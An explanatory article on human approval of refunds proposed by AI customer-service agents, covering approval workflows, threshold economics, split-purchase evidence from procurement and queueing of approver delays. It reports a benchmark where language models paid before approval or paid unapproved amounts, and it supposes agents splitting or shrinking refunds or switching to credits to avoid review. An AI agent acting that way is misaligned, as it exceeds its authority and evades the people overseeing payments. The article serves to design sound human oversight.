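# Human approval of refunds and concessions proposed by AI agents

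## How a refund reaches a human approver

Many firms now let an AI agent handle refund requests from customers. An agent is software built on a language model that talks to customers and can take actions, such as issuing a refund. A concession is anything of value that a firm gives a customer, including refunds, credits, discounts, waived fees and goodwill payments. Firms that trust the agent with small concessions often require a person, called the approver, to approve larger ones before they take effect. The approval threshold is the amount above which a concession needs an approver.

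Long before language models existed, banks used maker-checker controls, under which one party prepares a transaction and another releases it. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a version for online payments that covers refunds started by AI agents unless the firm removes it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* similarly lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until the firm has more confidence in the agent. Human approval may stop bad payments, or it may only add delay and wage costs, and a firm can't tell which without knowing how the approval step works.

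### From the customer's message to the log

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $400 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank, and the shop lets its AI agent pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. The agent has several steps to complete before it involves an approver. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade agents' work, lists the duties of a retail refund agent: verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for that item, confirm the customer is eligible, and refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, takes similar steps for damaged goods. It asks for an order number, fetches the order, checks the return window and asks for a description or photograph of the damage. In Intercom's example, Fin then pays refunds below $100 automatically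 and passes larger ones to a person.

In the coffee machine case, the agent has now proposed a $400 refund to the customer and given a reason, but no money has moved. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes how Intercom handles the approval. A card appears in the staff inbox, or in the workplace chat program Slack, with a question for the approver, the customer data the agent has already fetched, and fields to fill in, such as "Approved" and "Reason". The agent waits until someone submits an answer or a timer runs out. If the approver agrees, the agent goes on to the payment, and if the approver refuses, it tells the customer that the shop has declined the request.

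The payment software has to hold each refund until it is approved, because agents don't reliably wait when instructed to. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for language models, required the models to get approval for a specific action and amount. In 41 attempts, they paid before approval or paid a different amount. In one case, Google's Gemini read a revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although the existing approval covered only $43,650. Software that rejects any payment without a matching approval would have blocked all of these.

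Software that holds a refund for approval can also fail. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, explains that a firm can write a rule for which actions pause, and that the toolkit runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule gives a different result the second time, the action goes ahead and the toolkit ignores the approver's answer, even a refusal. This could happen if the rule depended on a daily refund budget that resets at midnight.

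An approver may be able to do more than accept or reject a refund. LangChain also lets a person edit the action, for instance by cutting the refund to $150 because the customer wants to keep the machine and replace the tank. Another option, "respond", sends the agent a written message in place of the action's result. It is meant for questions, and LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action because the message reaches the agent marked as a success. If an approver typed a refusal there, the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

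If nobody answers an approval request in Intercom's system, according to Perrott, the agent sends the customer a message, leaves the conversation and passes it to the staff. DBOS's *Reliable Customer Service Agent* is a worked example from a company that sells software for long-running processes. For orders above $1,000, its program emails an administrator and waits up to a week. It pays the refund only if the reply is "approve" and otherwise rejects it, even if there was no reply. If the administrator was on holiday, a customer with a valid claim would be refused without any person having made that decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a route to a second approver and treats blocking the action as the usual fallback.

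The firm decides what to tell the customer during the wait. The DBOS agent tells the customer about the manual review and continues to talk about other things, while the version of Fin that runs outside Intercom's own inbox sends nothing unless the firm has written a waiting message.

Once the approver says yes, the shop pays the $400 and records what happened. AWS recommends logging the approver's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the action under review, the decision and any escalation. It also advises firms to store the material behind the decision before they notify the approver. The standalone version of Fin doesn't keep such a record, so firms that use it have to log the decisions themselves. Without a log, a firm would struggle to run a post-payment audit, in which it checks a sample of the concessions it has already paid.

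### Approving an action or taking over the conversation

The card that Perrott describes has a second button, "Take over". An approver who submits an answer settles one question, and the agent resumes where it stopped. Pressing "Take over" instead gives the approver the whole conversation and stops the agent for good. People often call both "human in the loop", but someone who is only approving works from the card and whatever records they choose to open, whereas someone who has taken over can ask the customer for another photograph, offer a replacement machine or get a sense of whether the story is consistent.

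OpenAI distinguishes roughly two reasons for calling in a person. An agent that has failed several times to understand a customer should hand over the conversation. An agent that wants to do something risky needs oversight of that action, even if the conversation has gone well. The two can overlap in practice. In Intercom's damaged-goods example, refunds above $100 go to a human agent with all the information collected, so the amount triggers a handover. The distinction still matters when reading the research, because results about staff who run whole conversations are weak evidence about staff who answer yes or no to an approval card.

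### What an approver can add

An approver may know something that the agent doesn't. For example, a colleague in the warehouse may have mentioned that a whole batch of coffee machines shipped with bad tanks, or the customer may have phoned last week and already received a replacement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a person with AI help can outperform both the AI alone and the person alone, but the more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability over which this is possible. If an approver reads only the agent's own summary, the overlap is almost complete.

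A human approver can also supply authority that the agent lacks. The agent may have every relevant fact but no right to waive the 30-day return window for a customer who was in hospital, so someone else has to be able to make the exception and answer for it. That person need not work in customer support. Fin's *Procedures* (2026), a product announcement, gives the example of a finance manager who approves a refund from Slack.

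An approver who checks the same records afresh may also notice what the agent missed. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much that may be. It tested eight language models on decisions that included refund and fraud cases in a simulated shop, where the visible facts often pointed to the wrong answer and the deciding evidence was in order histories, logs or staff notes. Unaided, the models scored between 32% and 55% on the shopping decisions. Hints about where to look raised the scores by about 11 points on average. The cases were built to mislead, and the models are older than today's best, so a shop can't infer its own agent's error rate from these scores. The study also didn't test whether people would have found the evidence, which an approver can do only by opening records such as the order history.

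### How the step fails

A bad request is a proposed concession that the firm should refuse under its own policy, given the true facts. The coffee machine refund may satisfy every line of the policy and still be a bad request if the photograph shows somebody else's machine. The agent may also be at fault, for example if it proposes $400 when an honest customer is due $40. When the approver accepts a bad request, the firm loses money. The catch rate is the share of bad requests reaching an approver that the approver stops. Requests below the approval threshold never reach an approver, so a shop can have an excellent catch rate and still pay out most of its bad refunds.

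The opposite error is a wrong refusal, in which the approver turns down a concession the customer was due. An obvious cause is a record that looks suspicious. For example, a customer who returns half of all purchases looks like an abuser until someone checks the order history and finds that every return was an exchange for another size. Wrong refusals are harder to see in the accounts than bad payments because the money is lost later, when customers shop elsewhere. Retail Insight Network, a trade news site, reports a survey in which 71% of consumers said a poor experience made them less likely to shop with a retailer again.

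Human approval can also delay good refunds. Even if the approver makes no mistakes, every good request in the queue has to wait for review, and the customer may wait hours or days for money that the agent could have paid at once.

An approver can err by approving a bad request or refusing a good one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. A catch rate therefore means little by itself, since an approver who refused everything would catch every bad request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using tasks that involved email, documents and procurement. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the violations and refused about 8% of the legitimate actions.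 Those who saw the screen that stopped the most violations approved 24% and refused 14%, respectively. Only 20 volunteers used each screen, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

Rubber-stamping means approving requests without examining them. The shop pays for the approver's time and the customer still waits, yet every bad request goes through. AWS warns that firms encourage rubber-stamping when they send every agent action to a person, because this causes approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as someone handles many similar requests.

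### Where the evidence comes from

Very little research looks directly at people who approve refunds. More broadly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, found that most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) probably has the closest field setting. It examines a randomized experiment in customer service on Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Service workers there deal with a customer's whole problem, which is a broader job than approving a payment.

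Most of what we can say about refund approvers is inferred from people who do comparable work, such as programmers who check an agent's actions, clinicians who use computer advice, bank staff who release payments and security officers who screen bags. None of these jobs is exactly the same. For example, a weapon in a suitcase is somewhere in the X-ray image, but the evidence that a refund is bad may not be in the case file.

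### A shop with 2,000 refunds a day

The following example puts numbers on the trade-offs for an imaginary shop, using assumed figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The shop's agent proposes 2,000 refunds in a ten-hour day, and 2% of those in each size band are bad requests of average value.

| Size of refund | Refunds per day | Average refund | Total value | Bad requests per day | Value of bad requests |
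|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 1,400 | $25 | $35,000 | 28 | $700 |
| $50 to $200 | 480 | $100 | $48,000 | 9.6 | $960 |
| Above $200 | 120 | $400 | $48,000 | 2.4 | $960 |
| All | 2,000 | $65.50 | $131,000 | 40 | $2,620 |

The 2% is the prevalence, the share of items in a queue that are bad, and it may be too low. Retail Insight Network gives an industry estimate that 9% of all returns are fraudulent. Russell, in *Study*, cites a figure from Appriss Retail, which sells loss-prevention services, that fraud and abuse accounted for 14.2% of the value of goods returned in 2025. Neither figure describes what an approver would see, since an agent that checks orders and return windows should remove some bad requests before it proposes anything, and may add a few through its own mistakes. But if the prevalence were 9%, the 120 largest refunds would include about 11 bad requests a day instead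 of two or three.

Each review takes the approver four minutes, which costs the shop $2 at a wage of $30 an hour. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit, reports that court staff typically spend about that long on a case. The volunteers whom Hossain and colleagues studied were much quicker, with median times between 16 and 39 seconds depending on the screen. The $2 estimate is for an approver who opens the file and reads it, while a 30-second glance would cost 25 cents.

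## Setting the amount that needs a signature

If each review costs $2, some refunds are too small to be worth an approver's time. Whether the coffee machine shop's $200 approval threshold is sensible depends on how many requests are bad and how many of those the approver stops.

### The break-even amount

Let p be the prevalence, d the catch rate, A the amount of a refund and c the cost of a review. Among many refunds of the same size, a share p are bad, and the approver stops a share d of those. The average saving per review is therefore p × d × A, and reviews pay for themselves when

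p × d × A > c

or, equivalently, when A is greater than c ÷ (p × d). This is the break-even amount.

Suppose that 2% of requests are bad, as before, and that the approver stops half of the bad ones. In every 100 reviews, the approver sees two bad requests and stops one. The 100 reviews cost $200, so the shop gains only if the stopped request would have cost it more than $200. The table applies the same assumptions to a day's refunds.

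| Size of refund | Reviews per day | Cost of reviews | Bad payments stopped | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 1,400 | $2,800 | $350 | −$2,450 |
| $50 to $200 | 480 | $960 | $480 | −$480 |
| Above $200 | 120 | $240 | $480 | +$240 |

The $50 to $200 band and the band above $200 each contain $960 of bad requests a day. But the shop would have to review four times as many refunds in the lower band, spending $960 to save $480. Above $200, it would spend $240 to save the same amount.

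Strictly, A is the amount the shop would lose, which can be less than the refund. If the agent proposes refunding $400 to a customer who is due $40, the approver can save the shop only $360.

The break-even amount changes a lot with the prevalence and the catch rate, and a firm that has just introduced an agent knows neither. These are the break-even amounts for a $2 review:

| Prevalence | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 80% |
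|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,941 | $800 | $500 |
| 2% | $735 | $200 | $125 |
| 9% | $163 | $44 | $28 |

The 13.6% catch rate comes from a study of coding and is only an illustration here. If the approver caught that share of bad requests and 2% of requests were bad, the shop would spend $240 a day reviewing refunds above $200 to save about $131, so reviewing even this top band would lose money. But if 9% of requests were bad and the approver stopped half of them, the shop should review refunds as small as $44.

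A cheaper review can break even at a lower catch rate. A 30-second glance costs 25 cents, so for a $200 refund it would need to stop only 6.25% of bad requests.

### Delay, wrong refusals and recovery

Reviews have costs besides the approver's wages, and a firm can sometimes get a bad payment back. Let r be the share of a bad payment that the shop could recover later, w the cost of making a good request wait, f the share of good requests that the approver refuses, and L the loss from each wrong refusal. Reviews then pay when

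p × d × (1 − r) × A > c + (1 − p) × (w + f × L)

The left side is smaller than before because stopping a payment gains nothing if the shop would have recovered the money anyway. The right side is larger because every good request has to wait and the approver rejects some.

Suppose the shop could recover a quarter of each bad payment, the delay from each review costs it 50 cents, and the approver refuses 2% of good requests at a loss of $50 each. The cost of a review rises from $2 to $3.47 and the saving falls from 1 cent to 0.75 cents per dollar of refund, so the break-even amount rises to about $463. Refunds above $200 average $400, so reviewing all of them would lose the shop an average of 47 cents per review, although it would still gain from reviewing those above the break-even amount.

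Wrong refusals can easily cost more than the approver does. Hossain and colleagues measured a wrong-refusal rate of 8% with an ordinary approval prompt. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, the break-even amount would be about $855.

The loss from a wrong refusal may also grow with the refund, since a customer denied $400 has more reason to leave, or to dispute the charge with a bank, than one denied $20. If each wrong refusal cost the shop as much as the refund, no threshold would work in this example, because for every $100 under review the approver would save 75 cents by stopping bad requests and lose $1.96 by refusing good ones. The approver would have to keep wrong refusals well below 1% for reviews to save money at any amount.

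### The rules a payment system offers

Payment software limits which rules a firm can set. Stripe lets an administrator choose an action, such as creating a refund, and attach conditions to it. A condition can concern the amount, the person or software that started the action, or the number of requests within a set period. The administrator can join conditions with "and" or "or". The rule either pauses a matching request for a reviewer or blocks it. The imaginary shop, whose agent normally proposes 200 refunds an hour, could pause every refund above $200, and smaller ones too once there are more than 300 in an hour. The hourly limit would help if the agent malfunctioned or if customers shared a trick for getting money out of it.

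Software identifies itself to Stripe with an API key, a secret code that carries permissions. Firms can tag the keys they give to agents. By default, Stripe requires approval for refunds made with a tagged key, and it lists no minimum amount. A shop that kept this default would spend $4,000 a day on reviews to stop $1,310 of bad payments, and it would need more than 13 approvers working the full ten hours. That might be reasonable for the first week or two, when the shop doesn't yet know how often its agent is wrong. After that, the shop would do better to require approval only above a set amount.

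The default doesn't cover credit notes, which reduce what a customer owes on an invoice, or changes to a customer's credit balance, though Stripe can require approval for both. An agent that has to wait for approval to refund $400 might therefore be able to grant a $400 credit at once. The default also depends on the tag, so a firm that gave its agent the account's ordinary secret key would lose the default rules for agents. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that anyone with that key can do anything in the account, including issue refunds.

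Stripe allows only one active rule per action, so a shop probably can't write one refund rule that requires a team leader's review above $200 and another that requires a finance manager's review above $1,000. It would have to send the larger requests to the finance manager some other way.

### Staying below the limit

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to keep their requests below it. A customer who discovers that the shop refunds $200 immediately might ask for $200 today for a cracked tank and another $200 tomorrow for a faulty pump. An agent could also split a refund, without any dishonest intent. When Stripe holds a refund for approval, the agent receives an error and might try two smaller refunds to finish its task.

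The best evidence on how people behave around such limits comes from government purchasing. Many US officials carry payment cards with a limit on each purchase. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes a cardholder at the US National Archives who had a $5,000 limit and made two payments to one merchant for the same truck shipment, $3,209.77 and then $2,584.94 a minute later.

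Splitting can be common where nobody adds up the parts. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that staff at one US veterans' hospital had split 23 of 130 sampled purchases to avoid a $3,000 limit (VA OIG, 2017). The inspector general was following up an allegation, so the sample is weak evidence about other hospitals. The hospital's approving officials hadn't monitored the cardholders adequately. Across the department, the inspector general identified some 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Investigators found these by matching transaction records, so some may be innocent repeat purchases.

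Sometimes the amounts show that people are deliberately staying below a limit. The Fiscal Times' *Here's One Shocking Way the VA Wastes $6 Billion a Year* (2015) reported that staff at a veterans' hospital in the Bronx had bought prosthetic limbs at least 2,000 times for exactly $24,999, one dollar below their card limit. Economists call a cluster of amounts just below a threshold "bunching" and have studied it in much larger sets of government contracts.

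In *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, Carril (2021) examined US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Officials had to follow a much longer purchasing procedure for contracts above a threshold, which the government raised from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. Contracts bunched just below $100,000 before the change and just below $150,000 after it. Carril found several reasons to doubt that officials were splitting large purchases into smaller contracts to stay under the threshold. The bunching was almost the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once that year, and among offices that had bought a given product only once. The number of contracts also rose after the threshold increased, whereas splitting would have made it fall, because fewer purchases would have needed to be split.

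Officials seem to have mostly shrunk purchases to fit under the threshold, or given up on them. Carril estimated that the higher threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million in total. Contracts that went through the longer procedure also had more delays, cost overruns and later changes, so the extra scrutiny didn't clearly improve them.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, separate the two tactics using contracts from Colombia's national government. In their example, an official who expects to spend $7,250 and faces a limit of $7,112 can either shrink the estimate to $6,900 or make two purchases of $4,000 each. They found that shrinking was the main tactic at Colombia's lower threshold, while splitting seemed to matter more at the higher one.

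*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), a larger study that also covered local governments, found 49,631 more purchases just below the lower threshold than a smooth distribution would contain. These extra purchases made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the threshold. Colombia's thresholds rise each January with the minimum wage, and the spike rose with them, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it. Purchases near the threshold were only slightly more likely than others to have a similar purchase from the same supplier within 45 days. At least by this measure, splitting large purchases into smaller ones explained little of the spike.

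The contract studies and the card audits seem to disagree about splitting, and I suspect effort explains much of the difference.

Each part of a split contract needs its own purchasing procedure. In Ivars and Olave Cruz's model, officials avoid splitting when the gain doesn't justify the extra work. A cardholder can split a purchase just by using the card again. Refunds are more like card payments because an agent can issue a second one in seconds, so splitting is probably a bigger risk for refunds than the contract studies suggest.

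A shop's agent could also shrink refunds. It might offer a customer $199 back on a $400 coffee machine because it can pay that much immediately, without a signature. If the customer was due the full $400 and accepts the offer, they lose about half of what they were owed, and the approver never finds out.

A payment that starts below the threshold can also grow past it later. Colombian law lets officials enlarge a contract by up to half after they award it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that 46.2% of the contracts bunched below the higher threshold ended up above it. The equivalent in a shop would be a $190 refund followed by a $100 goodwill credit.

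People may also switch to a different kind of payment. For about four months before presidential elections, Colombia bans most direct contracts, which officials award without competition. Small purchases, which remain legal, rose by 18% during the bans. A shop that reviews refunds but not credits could see a similar shift from refunds to credits.

### Limits on running totals

A firm can deal with most of this by applying the threshold to the total of all concessions on an order, including the one the agent has just proposed. If the shop required approval for totals above $200, a customer who asked for $200 twice would get the first payment automatically, but the second request would go to an approver.

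A limit per order misses customers who spread their claims over many orders. Ten refunds of $45 in a month come to $450, but each is well below the $200 limit. The shop could set a second limit for each customer, such as $300 in 30 days. It could also cap what the agent pays in a day without approval. In the example, refunds of up to $200 normally total $83,000 a day, so a cap of $100,000 would leave room for a busy day and still limit the loss from a serious malfunction.

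These totals should include credits, discounts and waived fees, or customers and agents can avoid the limit by changing the type of concession. They should also include requests that are waiting for approval. Otherwise an agent could send a $400 refund for approval, pay $200 while it waits, and end up paying $600 if the approver agrees. Customers with several accounts are harder to handle. The shop can link accounts that share a payment card or address, but this will sometimes link members of the same household who have done nothing wrong. A business that buys 50 coffee machines will reach a $300 limit quickly, so large customers may need a higher one.

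Stripe's example conditions include a count of requests but no running total of money per order or customer. A firm that wants to limit those totals may have to track them in its own software and check them before sending a refund to Stripe.

A running total catches a split request late, because the shop has already paid the first $200 by the time the second $200 request reaches the approver. The limit still caps the loss, and the requests that cross it are probably bad more often than average. If 2% of requests were bad, reviewing a $190 refund would save $1.90 on average and cost $2. If 10% of the requests that crossed a customer's limit were bad, the same review would save $9.50.

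Firms can also search their records for past splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz flagged contracts of the same type from the same buyer if they fell within seven days of each other, had similar durations, and differed in value by no more than 30%. They call this method naive because an official could escape it by choosing unequal amounts or waiting longer. It would catch a $400 refund split into $190 and $210 but miss one split into $390 and $10, which a firm could catch by adding up the payments.

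### Risk that doesn't follow price

An amount threshold treats every $400 refund alike, though some are much safer than others. A $400 refund for a machine may carry little risk if the warehouse has confirmed that its batch had cracked tanks. A $60 refund to a new account with four earlier claims could be riskier.

The break-even formula can set a different threshold for each kind of request if the firm estimates prevalence (p) separately for each. With a $2 review and a 50% catch rate, reviewing a refund of amount A is worth the cost when the expected loss, p × A, is more than $4. Suppose 0.5% of refunds for a faulty batch are bad. The expected loss on a $400 refund is then $2, so the agent should pay it without review. If 10% of refunds to new accounts with several claims are bad, the expected loss on a $60 refund is $6, so an approver should review it.

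AWS recommends combining the type of action with signals such as how often requests arrive, where they come from, the time of day and recent anomalies. It advises firms to use fixed rules for the final classification. Text written to make a request look safe could mislead a language model that reads the customer's messages. The model can still suggest a classification, as long as fixed rules check it.

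AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and matching requests then go through. The shop's approver could authorise refunds of up to $400 for machines from the faulty batch until the end of the month. AWS says firms should keep such permissions narrow and revocable, and never approve all future actions of a given type.

Few other agent products had approval rules that adapted to risk as of April 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems asked users to approve actions as the agent worked, but none used risk-adaptive screening. The products named in the paper are mostly coding and general-purpose agents, so customer-service software may differ.

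### Revising the threshold from the log

A firm will have to guess p and d when it sets its first threshold. It can later replace the guesses with a measurement from its log of decisions, because the formula uses only the product p × d. That product is the number of refusals found to be correct on re-examination, divided by the total number of reviews.

Re-examining refusals matters because most of them may be wrong. In 30 days, the imaginary shop's approver reviews 3,600 refunds above $200. If 2% of those requests are bad and the approver catches half of them, about 36 refusals would be correct. If the approver also refused 2% of the good requests, about 71 refusals would be wrong. A manager who counted all 107 as savings would think the reviews were about three times as useful as they were.

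Thirty-six correct refusals in 3,600 reviews make p × d equal to 1%, which again gives a break-even amount of $200. But a month with 36 could easily have had 24 or 48 by chance, so the true break-even amount could plausibly be anywhere from about $150 to $300. The shop shouldn't change its threshold because of one good or bad week.

The log contains no reviews of ordinary refunds below the threshold, so the shop can't use it to decide whether to lower the threshold. The shop could send the approver 20 randomly chosen refunds a day from just below $200. That would cost $40 a day and, at the same 1% rate, produce about six correct refusals in a month, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The shop would need several months of these reviews, or evidence from checks after payment.

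To look for bunching, the shop can compare the number of refunds just below $200 with the numbers on either side of that range. Prices can also cause bunching, because a shop that sells a popular grinder for $199 will have many honest refunds of $199. The Colombian studies suggest a way to tell the two causes apart. If the shop moves the threshold to $170 and the bunching moves too, the threshold is the cause.

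Reviews may also deter bad requests, in which case the log would understate the value of the reviews. If dishonest customers know that someone checks refunds above $200, they may stop asking for them. The approver would then find few bad requests, and the shop might decide it was safe to raise the threshold, after which the large claims would return. To test this, the shop could review refunds above $200 for a random half of its customers and above $400 for the rest, then compare the losses in the two groups.

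Carril did a version of this calculation for the US government. The longer procedure cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and officials who acted in the government's interest handled more than 82% of purchases. Because the checks were costly and there were relatively few officials to guard against, Carril put the best threshold at $345,000, far above the $100,000 in force during the years behind the estimate. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) later raised the threshold from $250,000 to $350,000, effective 1 October 2025 (*Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*). The stated reason was inflation, so the increase doesn't confirm Carril's estimate. Inflation is also a reason to revisit a refund threshold, because a fixed dollar amount sends more ordinary refunds to the approver as prices rise.

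## How long requests wait for approval

In the break-even example, the delay from each review cost the shop a flat 50 cents. In practice, the delay depends on how many requests arrive and how many approvers are working, and a small change in either can lengthen the wait from a minute to hours. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to estimate the delay.

### Arrivals, review times and Little's law

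The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that reach the approvers each hour. The service time, s, is the average length of one review. Multiplying them gives the workload, E, in approver-hours of work arriving each hour. Utilisation is the share of their time that approvers spend reviewing, and it equals the workload divided by the number of approvers, n.

If the shop sent every refund above $50 to an approver, 600 requests would arrive in a ten-hour day, or 60 an hour. At four minutes each, they would take 4 approver-hours per hour. Five approvers would be busy 80% of the time. With only four, the queue would tend to keep growing. Requests arrive irregularly, so the approvers would sometimes sit idle for a few minutes, and they would have no spare capacity to make up the lost time.

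Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait:

Q = λ × T

A manager can estimate the average wait for approval without timing individual requests. The wait equals the average number of requests in the queue divided by the average number that arrive each hour. If 30 requests are usually waiting and 60 arrive each hour, the average wait is half an hour. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for any pattern of arrivals and review times, provided the queue isn't steadily growing or shrinking.

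### The Erlang C formula

A firm that hasn't yet set up its approval step has no queue to count. Call centres have the same problem when they decide how many people to hire, and many of them use a formula called Erlang C. Wolfram's *ErlangC*, a manual page for mathematical software, defines it as the probability that a new arrival has to wait at all. To calculate it:

X = (Eⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − E)

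Y = 1 + E + E² ÷ 2! + … + Eⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (n − 1)!

Chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + Y)

Here n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. X represents the times when every approver is busy, and Y the times when at least one is free. With a workload of 4 and five approvers, X is 42.7 and Y is 34.3, so a request has a 55% chance of waiting.

Requests that do have to wait spend an average of s ÷ (n − E) in the queue. The mean wait across all requests, including those that an approver opens immediately, is therefore

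T = chance of waiting × s ÷ (n − E)

For the five approvers, this comes to 0.55 × 4 ÷ 1, or about 2.2 minutes. The table gives the results for several teams.

| Refunds reviewed | Requests per hour | Approvers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50 | 60 | 4 | 100% | Near certain | Keeps growing |
| Above $50 | 60 | 5 | 80% | 55% | 2.2 minutes |
| Above $50 | 60 | 6 | 67% | 28% | 34 seconds |
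| Above $200 | 12 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Above $200 | 12 | 2 | 40% | 23% | 46 seconds |

### Why one approver is slower than five

With a $200 threshold, 12 requests an hour need approval. One approver can handle them at 80% utilisation, the same as the team of five, but the mean wait is 16 minutes, about seven times as long as with the team.

One reason is that a single approver is more likely to be busy when a request arrives, whereas someone in a larger team may be free to start on it. A difficult case also delays other requests less in a larger team. If one review takes 20 minutes, a lone approver can't handle any other requests in that time, but the other four members of a team of five can.

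The bigger team also clears its queue faster. Five approvers who can review 75 requests an hour and receive 60 have room for 15 more, so they can clear a backlog of 15 in an hour. A single approver who can review 15 an hour and receives 12 has room for only three more and would need five hours to clear the same backlog, although both the team and the single approver have 20% of their time free.

Some customers will wait much longer than the average. With one approver, about 18% of requests wait more than half an hour and 4% wait more than an hour. With five approvers, fewer than 5% wait ten minutes or more.

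Small changes in review time matter a great deal when one person is this busy. These are the waits for a single approver who receives 12 requests an hour:

| Average review time | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 4.5 minutes | 90% | 40.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100% | Keeps growing |

If a new policy made the approver spend 30 seconds opening one more record in each case, customers would wait an extra 25 minutes. A manager who saw only the longer review time would probably not expect that.

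Hiring a second approver would cut the shop's mean wait to 46 seconds, but each approver would be idle 60% of the time. It may be cheaper to train several support staff to approve refunds and have them do other work until a request arrives, though this helps only if they stop that work promptly.

### When requests arrive faster than approvers can review them

Erlang C applies to a steady flow of requests. If a bad batch of coffee machines goes out, or customers return unwanted presents after Christmas, requests can arrive faster than the approvers can review them. The wait is then simpler to calculate.

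Suppose the shop has five approvers and reviews everything above $50. Requests needing review rise from 60 an hour to 90 and stay there for four hours. The approvers can review 75 an hour, so the queue grows by 15 an hour and reaches 60. A customer whose request joins at that point waits about 48 minutes. Requests then fall back to 60 an hour, but the approvers can reduce the backlog by only 15 an hour, so clearing it takes another four hours. The surge delays requests for eight hours of a ten-hour day, and the average wait during those eight hours is about 24 minutes.

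If a sixth approver joined when the surge began, the team could handle requests roughly as fast as they arrived, which would prevent most of the backlog. If the same person joined only when the surge ended, the team would clear the queue in two hours instead of four. Both options require someone the shop can call on at short notice.

The shop could also raise its threshold to $200 until the queue was under control, which would normally remove 80% of the requests. This is risky if the surge comes from a faulty agent or from a trick that customers are sharing, because the shop would relax its checks when bad requests were most common. It should at least look at a few of the new requests before raising the threshold.

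Absences can do more harm than surges. If the shop's only approver for refunds above $200 is ill for a day and nobody takes over, 120 requests pile up. On returning, the approver can handle three extra reviews an hour, so catching up takes 40 working hours.

### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at random around a constant average rate, that any approver can take any request, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that many reviews are short and a few are very long. With an average of four minutes, about 5% of reviews would take more than 12 minutes. If every review took exactly four minutes, the single approver's mean wait would halve to eight minutes. A shop can get some of this reduction by passing difficult cases to a specialist.

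Telephone call centres have tested these assumptions for decades. In *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, Koole and Mandelbaum (2002) describe queueing models as a standard tool for managers, but say that modern call centres strain the theory beyond its limits. A common complaint is that Erlang C ignores callers who hang up. *Telephone Call Centers*, a widely cited review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, recommended a version called Erlang A, which lets callers abandon the queue. Abandonment matters less for refund approvals, because a request stays in the queue even if the customer closes the chat.

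Working hours matter more, because an agent can propose refunds all night but most approvers go home. If approvers work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, a request that arrives just after they leave on Friday waits 62 hours before anyone can open it. Overnight requests also delay the next day's approvals. If 24 refunds above $200 arrived during the night, the shop's single approver would need eight hours to clear them while keeping up with new ones.

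Approvers may also have other duties. A finance manager who checks the approval queue once an hour would find about 12 requests each time. The average request would wait 30 minutes for the manager to check the queue, then more than 20 minutes while the manager handled the requests ahead of it. The manager could cut the wait most easily by checking more often.

Customers who hear nothing may write again, which adds to the approver's work. Suppose a quarter of them ask where their money is, and each question takes the single approver two minutes. The approver's utilisation then rises from 80% to 90%, and the mean wait roughly doubles, to more than half an hour. Longer waits prompt more questions. The agent can prevent much of this by telling customers when to expect an answer and by replying to their follow-up questions itself.

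A firm should therefore use the formula as a rough guide when it first hires approvers, and then measure the actual waits. The log should already contain the time of each request and answer. The mean alone would hide the long waits for weekend requests, so the firm should also look at the longest 5% of waits.

### When nobody answers

A request can also wait because nobody knows it exists. Stripe lets a firm choose who reviews refunds that need approval, either by naming individuals or by selecting everyone with a certain role, such as support specialist. It emails only the reviewers named individually. If the firm selects a role and nobody checks the list of requests, a refund request could sit there until it expires after 14 days.

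The agent may not find out what happened either. Stripe sends the approver's decision later in a separate notice, and sends further notices if the request expires or an approved refund fails. The shop has to write software to receive these notices. If the software ignores an expiry notice, the customer may never get an answer. If it treats approval as payment, the agent may tell a customer that a failed refund is on its way.

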